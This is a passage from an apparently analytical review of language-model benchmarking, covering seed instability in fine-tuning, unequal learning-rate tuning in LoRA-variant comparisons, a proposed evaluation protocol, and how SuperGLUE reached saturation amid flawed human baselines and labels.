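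Researchers had often blamed instability on small training sets. To test this, Mosbach's group cut CoLA, MRPC and QNLI to 1,000 training examples each. With three epochs, many more runs failed. When they trained for as many steps as on the full dataset, the variation fell almost to its original level, although average scores were still lower. Chen's group similarly found that, on WiC, the methods varied about as much with 1,000 examples as with 2,000 after the same number of steps.

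This raises a doubt about Chen's results on small tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute full fine-tuning's poor scores there to overfitting, where the model fits the training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. Mosbach's group found no such decline on RTE, even when the training error was almost zero. Chen's group stopped training after ten epochs without a lower error on the selection data, and full fine-tuning took fewer than 100 steps on COPA. Longer training might have improved its scores, though nobody in these studies tested that on COPA.

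Failed runs can also make identical data look like two different tasks. Zhou and colleagues report a five-seed mean of 84.0 on RTE as part of GLUE, but 69.6 on RTE as part of SuperGLUE, where the standard deviation is 18.2. Three runs at about 84.5% and two that always gave the less common answer, which scores 47.3%, would produce this mean and deviation. Most likely, two of the five SuperGLUE runs failed and the other three did as well as the GLUE runs.

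Chen's group also concludes that parameter-efficient methods become more stable when they train fewer parameters, but the evidence is thin. On COPA, the standard deviation for adapters rose from 3.4 for the smallest version to 5.4 for the largest, a difference just short of significant with 20 runs of each. For LoRA, it rose only from 9.1 to 9.2.

### Gains that shrink when every method gets the same tuning

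Before comparing fine-tuning methods, researchers have to choose settings for each one. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each training step. If both methods use the same learning rate, a new method can appear better only because that rate suits it and doesn't suit the older method.

*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) checked 64 papers that propose variants of LoRA. Forty-six of them reported results from a single fixed learning rate. Only one considered the learning rate, the rank (the width of LoRA's thin matrices) and the batch size (the number of examples per training step) together.

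Lee's group then tuned plain LoRA and nine variants in the same way. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on mathematics problems, using learning rates that covered three orders of magnitude. Averaged over three runs, every method at its best learning rate scored within 0.84 points of the top method. They also compared LoRA with four of the variants on larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and the best scores differed by at most 1.8 points.

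PiSSA, a LoRA variant, starts LoRA's two matrices from the strongest components of the pretrained weights. On Gemma-3-1B, another small model, PiSSA beat plain LoRA by 4.9 points at a learning rate of 0.000063 and lost by 4.3 points at 0.0011. When each method used its best learning rate, PiSSA led by 0.2 points.

Lee and colleagues attribute these different best learning rates to differences in how sharply the training error curves around the current parameters. Large steps overshoot on a sharply curved surface, so the best learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the curvature. On Qwen3-0.6B, the curvature at PiSSA's starting point was about ten times that of plain LoRA, and PiSSA's best learning rate was about ten times lower.

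With only three runs of each, however, the difference between LoRA and PiSSA on Gemma has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the true difference could well be a point in either direction. Lee's group also notes that in an earlier study with a thorough search, LoRA-One, a variant the group did not test, beat LoRA by about 2 points.

Batch size can also bias a comparison. PiSSA starts from the strongest components of the pretrained weights and MiLoRA from the weakest, yet their original papers report that each beats LoRA on the same benchmarks. In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) retested both on grade-school mathematics with a seven-billion-parameter model, searching for the best learning rate at every batch size. PiSSA did better with large batches and MiLoRA with small ones, consistent with the batch sizes used in their original papers. Plain LoRA scored highest of all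 at its best batch size.

The mathematics tasks in both studies are harder than most of GLUE, so hard tasks do not prevent this bias. It also affects GLUE. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 variants with RoBERTa-base on all nine GLUE tasks at seven learning rates. One variant, HiRA, multiplies LoRA's update by the pretrained weights, entry by entry, and needs a much higher learning rate. The table gives GLUE averages.

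| Learning rate | LoRA | HiRA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 69.8 | 53.2 |
| 0.0001 | 79.7 | 65.7 |
| 0.0005 | 68.7 | 77.3 |
| 0.001 | 43.6 | 79.6 |
| Best rate for each | 79.7 | 79.6 |

Depending on the learning rate, HiRA is 17 points behind LoRA or 36 points ahead. With the best rate for each, they are 0.1 points apart.

He and colleagues single out one variant, RaSA, as clearly better than LoRA on GLUE, by 81.37 to 79.66. RaSA shares part of its matrices across the network's layers. More than half of its lead comes from WNLI, where it scored 56.34 and LoRA scored 47.89, a difference of six answers out of 71. Several runs that had learned nothing also scored 56.34, so RaSA probably gained those points by always giving the more common answer.

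The rest of RaSA's lead depends on using one learning rate for all nine tasks. LoRA did better on CoLA, RTE and STS-B at 0.0005 than at 0.0001, but at the higher rate its F1 on QQP fell to zero, which sharply lowered its average. If each method uses its best learning rate up to 0.001 on each task, LoRA averages 85.1 on the eight tasks other than WNLI and RaSA 84.9. These figures come from one seed, and He et al. used the same data to choose the best of ten epochs and to compute the final score, so neither ranking is reliable.

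Chen's study did not tune every method equally either. The group tried eight learning rates and two batch sizes for each method, which makes 16 combinations for full fine-tuning and BitFit. The other methods have extra settings, and a full search takes 48 combinations for adapters and 64 each for LoRA and prefix tuning. Only two of the eight learning rates lie in the range that Mosbach's group used for full fine-tuning. The study's separate selection data keeps lucky trials from inflating the final score, but a method with a finer search can still end up with better settings.

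### A protocol for comparing fine-tuning methods

These problems suggest a procedure that would make a comparison on GLUE or SuperGLUE much easier to trust.

1. Set aside selection data. Choose checkpoints and settings on part of the training set, and use the development set only for the final score. On a task as small as CB, give each seed a different random slice, so that no single slice decides the result.

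2. Give every method the same tuning budget. Fix the number of trials in advance and let each method search its own range of learning rates. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, extend the range. Where this takes too much compute, Lee and Lee suggest tuning the batch size on a smaller model with a lower rank. They advise keeping the full training set, because the best batch size changed with the amount of data but hardly at all with the size of the model.

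3. Train the chosen settings again with several new seeds, since the scores from the tuning runs are biased upwards. Report the mean, the standard deviation and the number of failed runs. A mean of 70 could come from five mediocre runs or from three good ones and two failures, and the remedy is different in each case.

4. Use paired tests. For each test item, calculate the share of runs in which each method answered correctly, and subtract one share from the other. A bootstrap that resamples both the items and the seeds then gives an error for the average difference that includes both kinds of noise. With many comparisons, the threshold should be stricter. For 48 of them, the simplest correction divides 5% by 48, which requires a p-value of about 0.001.

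5. Report every task separately, next to the score for always giving the same answer. Readers can then see when a task such as WSC has not separated the methods, and can recalculate the average without it.

6. Choose tasks for the size of the difference expected. To detect a true difference of δ points between two methods with 80% power, when each run has a standard deviation of s, a researcher needs about

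n = 2 × (2.8s / δ)²

runs of each method. The next table applies this to a one-point difference, using the standard deviations of full fine-tuning and adapters in Chen's results. The last column gives the minimum detectable effect for two trained models, however stable the training was.

| Task | Development items | Standard deviation of one run | Runs of each method for a one-point difference | Smallest difference the items can show |
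|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 9,815 | 0.19 | 2 (the minimum for measuring noise) | 0.9 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 0.83 | 11 | 2.0 |
| WiC | 638 | 1.96 | 60 | 5.3 |
| RTE | 277 | 2.61 | 110 | 7.4 |
| COPA | 100 | 4.51 | 320 | 14 |
| CB | 56 | 13.26 | 2,800 | 15 |

Among Chen's twelve tasks, only QQP has enough development items to detect an expected difference of half a point, since its 40,430 items make differences of about 0.4 points detectable. If the expected difference is ten points, three or four runs of each method on COPA would reduce the seed noise enough, but its 100 development items would still be too few. COPA's 500 test items on SuperGLUE's private server are enough to detect a difference of about 6 points.

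## How SuperGLUE reached its own ceiling and where it is still used

The best models took about 20 months to pass SuperGLUE's human baseline of 89.8, but they closed most of the gap in the first five.

| Date | System | SuperGLUE score | Lead over people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 baseline | BERT | 69.0 | −20.8 |
| 2019 baseline | BERT++ | 71.5 | −18.3 |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | 84.6 | −5.2 |
| October 2019 | T5 | 88.9 | −0.9 |
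| 5 January 2021 | T5 + Meena | 90.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 January 2021 | DeBERTa | 90.3 | 0.5 |
| July 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 | 90.6 | 0.8 |
| October 2022 | Vega v2 | 91.3 | 1.5 |

The best baseline that Wang and colleagues published was BERT++, which is BERT with an extra round of training on a larger, related dataset for four of the tasks. They expected the remaining gaps to be hard to close. According to the survey *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021), Facebook's RoBERTa closed more than two-thirds of the remaining gap in less than three months, and Google's T5 followed less than three months later.

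The survey also lists a score of 71.8 for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. GPT-3 was not fine-tuned, and its prompt included only 32 solved examples of each task. It scored higher than the fine-tuned BERT but 17 points lower than T5.

Two systems passed the human baseline within a day of each other. Endicott, in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, dates Google's score of 90.2 to 5 January 2021 and Microsoft's 90.3 to the next day. Microsoft's score came from an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several trained models. A single DeBERTa model scored 89.9, 0.1 points above the human baseline. Microsoft said the model was "by no means" at a human level of language understanding.

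Sam Bowman, one of SuperGLUE's creators, told VentureBeat that he saw no reason to expect the suite to detect further progress beyond "a small remaining margin", and that no successor was on the way (*AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*).

Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 took first place in July 2021, only 0.3 points ahead of DeBERTa. The task scores in *ERNIE 3.0* (2021) show that this lead came from two tasks. ERNIE 3.0 got two more answers right on WSC and four more on CB, while DeBERTa had a slightly higher average on the other six tasks.

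### The top of the leaderboard in 2023

Microsoft's *Efficiently and effectively scaling up language model pretraining* announced the next leader, Turing NLR v5, which ranked first on GLUE and SuperGLUE at the same time. *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (2022) describes Vega v2, which led SuperGLUE from 8 October 2022.

Vega v2 was still first when Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues examined the leaderboard in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023). People ranked eighth on SuperGLUE and 23rd on GLUE. The table shows scores for the top five systems and for people, with only the F1 score for CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD.

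| Task | Vega v2 | ST-MoE-32B | Turing NLR v5 | ERNIE 3.0 | PaLM 540B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 90.5 | 92.4 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 91.9 | 89.0 |
| CB | 98.6 | 96.9 | 95.9 | 98.6 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| COPA | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| MultiRC | 88.2 | 89.6 | 88.4 | 88.6 | 88.7 | 81.8 |
| ReCoRD | 94.4 | 95.1 | 96.4 | 94.7 | 94.2 | 91.7 |
| RTE | 96.0 | 93.5 | 94.1 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 93.6 |
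| WiC | 77.4 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 80.0 |
| WSC | 98.6 | 96.6 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 95.9 | 100.0 |
| SuperGLUE score | 91.3 | 91.2 | 90.9 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 89.8 |

The five systems span 0.9 points, from Vega v2 in first place to PaLM in fifth. By the standard error formula, that difference has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points from the choice of test items, so it is barely statistically significant. The gaps between neighbours, 0.1 to 0.3 points, could easily be due to chance. Four more correct answers on WSC account for over a third of Vega v2's lead over PaLM.

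Vega v2 has odd results on the two diagnostic sets that don't count towards the score. On the entailment items inherited from GLUE, its correlation (multiplied by 100) is −0.4, no better than guessing, while the other four systems score between 67.8 and 72.9. On Winogender, which tests for gender bias, it scores 100 on gender parity, the percentage of sentence pairs differing only in a pronoun's gender for which a system gives the same answer to both. A system that always gives the same answer would also score 100. Most likely, the team submitted placeholder answers for both sets.

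The number of tasks on which machines beat people depends on whether Winogender is included. Declerck and Tedeschi's group counts six out of ten, including Winogender, where Vega v2 scored 100 and people scored 99.3. On the eight tasks that count toward the SuperGLUE score, the best of the five systems beats people on five and loses on COPA, WiC and WSC.

### Weaknesses in the human baselines

Declerck and colleagues argue that the comparison with people was unfair on almost every task. One reason is that systems answered the full test set, while people often answered a small part of it. The last column of the table uses the best of the five systems on each task, with F1 for CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD.

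| Task | Items people answered | Items systems answered | Hourly pay | People's lead over the best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 | 3,245 | $23.75 | −3.4 |
| CB | 100 | 250 | $23.75 | −2.8 |
| COPA | 100 | 500 | $23.75 | 0.6 |
| WSC | 100 or 146 | 146 | $23.75 | 1.4 |
| RTE | 500 | 3,000 | $17 | −2.4 |
| WiC | 300 | 1,400 | Not stated | 2.3 |
| MultiRC | 166 passages | 166 passages | Not stated | −7.8 |
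| ReCoRD | 10,000 | 10,000 | $3.60 | −4.7 |

(The paper gives both figures for WSC. It makes little difference, since people got every item right.)

The human average is imprecise because it comes from small samples. A score of 89% on 100 BoolQ items, for example, has a standard error of 3.1 points. Sampling error on BoolQ, RTE and WiC alone gives the human SuperGLUE score a standard error of about 0.5 points. DeBERTa's ensemble beat the human score by 0.5 points, and the single model beat it by 0.1. Vega v2's lead of 1.5 points is harder to explain by sampling error.

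The method of scoring people also differed between tasks. For most tasks, several workers labelled each item and the majority answer counted, but the WiC score is an average of individual annotators, who scored between 79% and 82%. A majority vote would probably have raised the WiC score. On the other tasks, voting lifts the human scores above those of a typical individual, much as an ensemble improves on a single model.

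Declerck's group suspects that low pay explains some of the weak human scores. This fits MultiRC and ReCoRD, the two tasks where machines lead by the most, because pay for each was low or unstated. But the BoolQ annotators were among the best paid and still scored 3.4 points below the machines, while people outscore machines on WiC, where pay is also unstated. The eight tasks differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't show how much pay mattered.

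#### Wrong labels

Some of the labels are wrong. For a MultiRC question about what factors change the motion of a moving object, the answer key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. The key for another question accepts both 2002 and 2007 as the year the psychologist Albert Bandura won an award, although the passage supports only 2007. A careful reader loses points on such items, and can get an exact match on the first question only by reproducing the mistake.

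CB has a different fault. In one item, a speaker says of a writer's books, "I don't think they've ever made a movie, do you?" The hypothesis is that they have made one, and the label is "contradiction". Declerck and colleagues argue that it should be "neutral" because the speaker doesn't know. They found that CB items are often labelled "contradiction" when the premise negates the hypothesis with a phrase such as "don't think". A model can learn that rule from the training set, but an annotator who reasons about what the speaker knows will be scored as wrong.

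For WiC, the researchers asked 25 people at a language technology conference to judge six items. The majority disagreed with the official label on three of them. For example, 18 of the 25 thought that "picture" has the same sense in "a depressing picture of life in Poland" and "no clear picture of himself", but WiC labels the senses as different. This doesn't show how common disputed labels are in WiC as a whole, because there were only six items and the researchers had already picked out at least some of them as doubtful.

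#### How much depends on MultiRC

MultiRC, which the table leaves out, matters most for the claim that machines had overtaken people. DeBERTa beat people on only three of the eight tasks, but its lead on MultiRC was 9.1 points when F1 and exact match are averaged.

| | All eight tasks | Without MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.8 | 93.1 |
| ERNIE 3.0 | 90.6 | 92.7 |
| T5 + Meena, July 2021 | 90.4 | 92.5 |
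| DeBERTa | 90.3 | 92.3 |

All three systems score below people when MultiRC is excluded. In 2019, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* had already reported that T5 beat people by a large margin on MultiRC and ReCoRD but trailed them overall. Raffel and colleagues suggested that the metrics for these two tasks may favour machine-made answers. Labels that a model can learn to imitate would also favour models.

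Declerck and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence of superhuman performance, but also that nobody has ruled it out. That seems right for the early claims. By January 2021 the best systems scored about as well on these test sets as briefly trained annotators, and which group scored higher depended on one flawed task. A more precise human baseline would not have settled whether the systems understood English as well as people do.

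### An index of saturation

Passing the human baseline is also a poor sign that a benchmark has stopped working, since models can score above it and still differ clearly from one another. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) therefore leave human scores out of their definition of saturation. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest the benchmark allows in practice. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are not close to that limit, they call the benchmark stagnated. A stagnated benchmark may start to separate models again when a better kind of model arrives.

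Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, both written as fractions:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

R is the gap measured in standard errors. If the top five models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows, the index falls towards 0. The researchers call an index below 0.01 very low, up to 0.3 low, up to 0.7 moderate, up to 0.9 high, and above 0.9 very high.

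In the ordinary formula for a standard error, m would be the number of test items, n. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n by default, because some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of items and would otherwise get tiny standard errors and very low index values.

#### The index on SuperGLUE's own tasks

On BoolQ, the five leaders of 2023 scored between 90.5 and 92.4. By default, the 3,245 test items count as only 57, which gives a standard error of 5.2 points, an R of 0.36, and a high index of 0.88. Counting all 3,245 items gives a standard error of 0.69 points, an R of 2.7, and a very low index of about 0.00055. The same calculation works for the other tasks that SuperGLUE scores by accuracy alone.

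| Task | Test items | Highest of the five | Lowest of the five | Index, default | Index, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | 1,400 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 0.996 | 0.87 |
| BoolQ | 3,245 | 92.4 | 90.5 | 0.88 | 0.00055 |
| WSC | 146 | 98.6 | 95.9 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| COPA | 500 | 99.4 | 97.4 | 0.75 | 0.002 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 96.0 | 92.6 | 0.55 | Below 0.0001 |

These models lead the overall table, but not necessarily each task. The older T5 + Meena and T5 entries scored 91.4 and 91.2 on BoolQ, higher than both ERNIE 3.0 and Vega v2. If the two older entries replace them, the gap on BoolQ shrinks to 1.2 points and the index rises to 0.95 with the default and 0.04 with all items.

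Neither version of the index reliably measures how saturated BoolQ is. The default version tends to overstate saturation on large tests. It would rate BoolQ as highly saturated even if the top five models' scores spanned 3.1 points, or 4.5 ordinary standard errors. The version that uses all items can understate saturation. If five equally good models answer the same questions, and pairing halves the variance of their differences as Sida Wang found, the best and worst scores will typically be about 1.2 standard errors apart. That gives an index of 0.26, which would be rated as low saturation even though the models don't really differ.

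The index is more useful for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether any one of them is saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced the square root of the number of items with the number itself, the order of the 60 benchmarks in their study changed little (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category. They report that most moved to a neighbouring category, whereas BoolQ, in the example above, moves by three.

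#### Saturated or stagnated

WiC is the only task in the table on which the five systems are close together by either calculation. Their scores are also below the human 80%. T5 had already scored 76.9 in 2019, so three years of progress on other tasks added less than a point here. The models may all have lacked the same ability, or the doubtful labels may limit the achievable score to not far above 77%.

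The index doesn't distinguish between these. It estimates the ceiling from the best observed score, so the top models are near the ceiling by construction. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and their examples show it. MATH-500 has an index of 0.92, with the top five models scoring between 98.2% and 99.2%, while LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has a higher index of 0.99 even though the best models reached only about 79%.

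Majumdar used the same index to look for limits that no model can pass. Mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had nearly perfect top scores. Some question-answering sets, such as Natural Questions and QuAC, and most writing benchmarks had a high index even though their top scores were well below perfect. Majumdar takes this as a sign that the questions leave out information a model would need. That is plausible for ambiguous questions, but the index doesn't test this explanation.

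### What saturated benchmarks have in common

The study by Akhtar's group covers 60 benchmarks, including GLUE, SuperGLUE and BoolQ. Of the 60, 29 had a high or very high index, 14 of them very high. Because of the default formula, an ordinary significance test might still find differences among the top models on those 29.

Benchmarks with larger test sets had a lower index, partly because the formula includes the number of items. If two tests produce the same scores but one has 16 times as many items, the larger test's R is twice as large. The practical advice still holds, because larger tests measure small differences better. On SuperGLUE's WSC, for example, the 2.7-point gap among the five leaders is 1.4 standard errors with 146 items, but it would be 4.4 on a test as large as WiC.

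Older benchmarks were more often saturated. Of those less than two years old, 43% had a high index, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That difference is not statistically significant by itself, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a model that included all the properties. Popularity, measured by citations, had no clear effect after allowing for age. Akhtar and colleagues think that repeated tuning against a fixed target gradually pushes scores together, though they note that they can't establish the cause from their data.

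They also found no difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private test data, and concluded that secrecy does not prevent it. But only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test data. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. So although the study provides no evidence that private test sets help, the sample is too small to provide more than very weak evidence that they don't.

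The best systems outscored people on SuperGLUE in under two years, despite private labels and a cap on submissions. Private labels prevent a model from memorising the answers, but they don't slow real improvement, such as T5's gains from a larger model and more text, so they can't be relied on to keep a benchmark difficult. They also stop outsiders from running paired tests on the leading systems, which is a drawback when scores are near the ceiling.

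Benchmarks written or selected by experts were more promising, as they tended to be less saturated than others of similar age. The study's other suggestions are to refresh test items regularly, report error bars next to scores, and decide in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark.

### Who still uses GLUE and SuperGLUE

How well a benchmark separates models depends on which models are compared. On the same SuperGLUE test items, the five sizes of T5 span 25.6 points, while the top five systems of 2023 span 0.9. SuperGLUE also separated different ways of using a model long after the best fine-tuned systems had reached similar scores. Declerck and colleagues quote scores of 58.0 on COPA and 64.6 on WiC for ChatGPT used without fine-tuning, compared with 99.4 and 77.7 for the best systems in their table. Some of that gap may come from the prompts, since 58.0 on COPA is close to guessing.

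Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, apply the same principle to 41 small language models on tests of recognising what a user wants. On one test, SNIPS, 32 of the 41 score above 80%, so the researchers recommend giving it less weight, although it still separates the other nine from the rest. On a harder test, MASSIVE, the average score is only 43%, but none of the differences among the top five models is significant with 500 items, which shows that low scores don't guarantee a test can rank the best models.

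Developers of the strongest models now compete mainly on other tests. One is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions on which the top five models' scores span 11.4 points in the data from Akhtar's group. That study's 60 benchmarks include GLUE and SuperGLUE, but this doesn't show that developers still report those scores for new frontier models. The researchers took some benchmarks from widely cited papers, and the company reports they reviewed go back to January 2022, the year PaLM and Vega v2 joined the SuperGLUE leaderboard.

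#### Compact encoders

GLUE remains a standard test for encoders, which are BERT-style models that turn text into numbers for classification or search instead of writing a reply. *ModernELECTRA* (November 2026) compares small encoders on GLUE's development sets, excluding WNLI.

| Model | GLUE, development sets |
|---|---|
| BERT-small | 79.0 |
| Ettin-Enc-32m | 83.5 |
| MiniLM-L12 | 84.6 |
| EdgeCoder-31M | 86.0 |
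| ModernBERT-base | 88.4 |

The scores span 9.4 points, far more than the 1.0 point between the first and ninth systems on the GLUE leaderboard in January 2022. The choice of items gives the difference between two such averages a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, so most of this ranking probably reflects real differences between the systems.

The closer comparisons are less reliable. The paper's own model, EdgeCoder-31M, was run with one seed, and its score on each task is the best from up to 40 combinations of settings, all scored on the same data. The other models' scores come from earlier papers. The Ettin paper used the same procedure, so EdgeCoder's 2.5-point lead over the Ettin model is the fairest comparison in the table.

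#### Models trained on little text

In the BabyLM challenge, researchers pretrain language models on about as much text as a child might encounter. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 10 million and 100 million words for the two standard tracks and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. Teams may go through the text up to ten times and use any amount of computation (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026). BERT's pretraining text was 33 times as long as the larger limit.

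The official 2026 evaluation fine-tunes each model on seven tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists them as BoolQ, MultiRC, RTE, WSC, MRPC, QQP and MNLI. This selection leaves out CB and COPA, two of SuperGLUE's noisiest tasks, but keeps WSC, on which many models learn only to give the more common answer. It also leaves out ReCoRD, the task that best separated the T5 models.

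Entrants use the combined score to check whether a change in training has helped or harmed a model. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), for example, reinforcement learning barely changed the (Super)GLUE scores of a model trained on dialogue, and the scores stayed below the challenge's baseline. Small changes are hard to interpret because changing the random seed can shift a seven-task average by more than the difference between models, as it did in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*.

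#### Other languages and fine-tuning research

Translated tasks can separate models in languages where the models are weaker. *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026) reports a Matthews correlation of 50.9 on a Latvian version of COPA for its best model, a DeBERTa with 111 million parameters. Most multilingual and earlier Latvian encoders scored below 20. If the two answers are equally common and the errors are balanced, a score of 50.9 corresponds to about 75% accuracy and a score below 20 to less than 60%. That puts the best Latvian model close to the 81% at which two-choice items are most informative, while the leaders on the English version score 97% or more.

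Researchers also continue to use both suites to study fine-tuning. The 2025 study of random seeds by Zhou and colleagues and the 2026 comparison of LoRA variants by He, Ye and colleagues both used versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 model that still has room to improve on many of these tasks.
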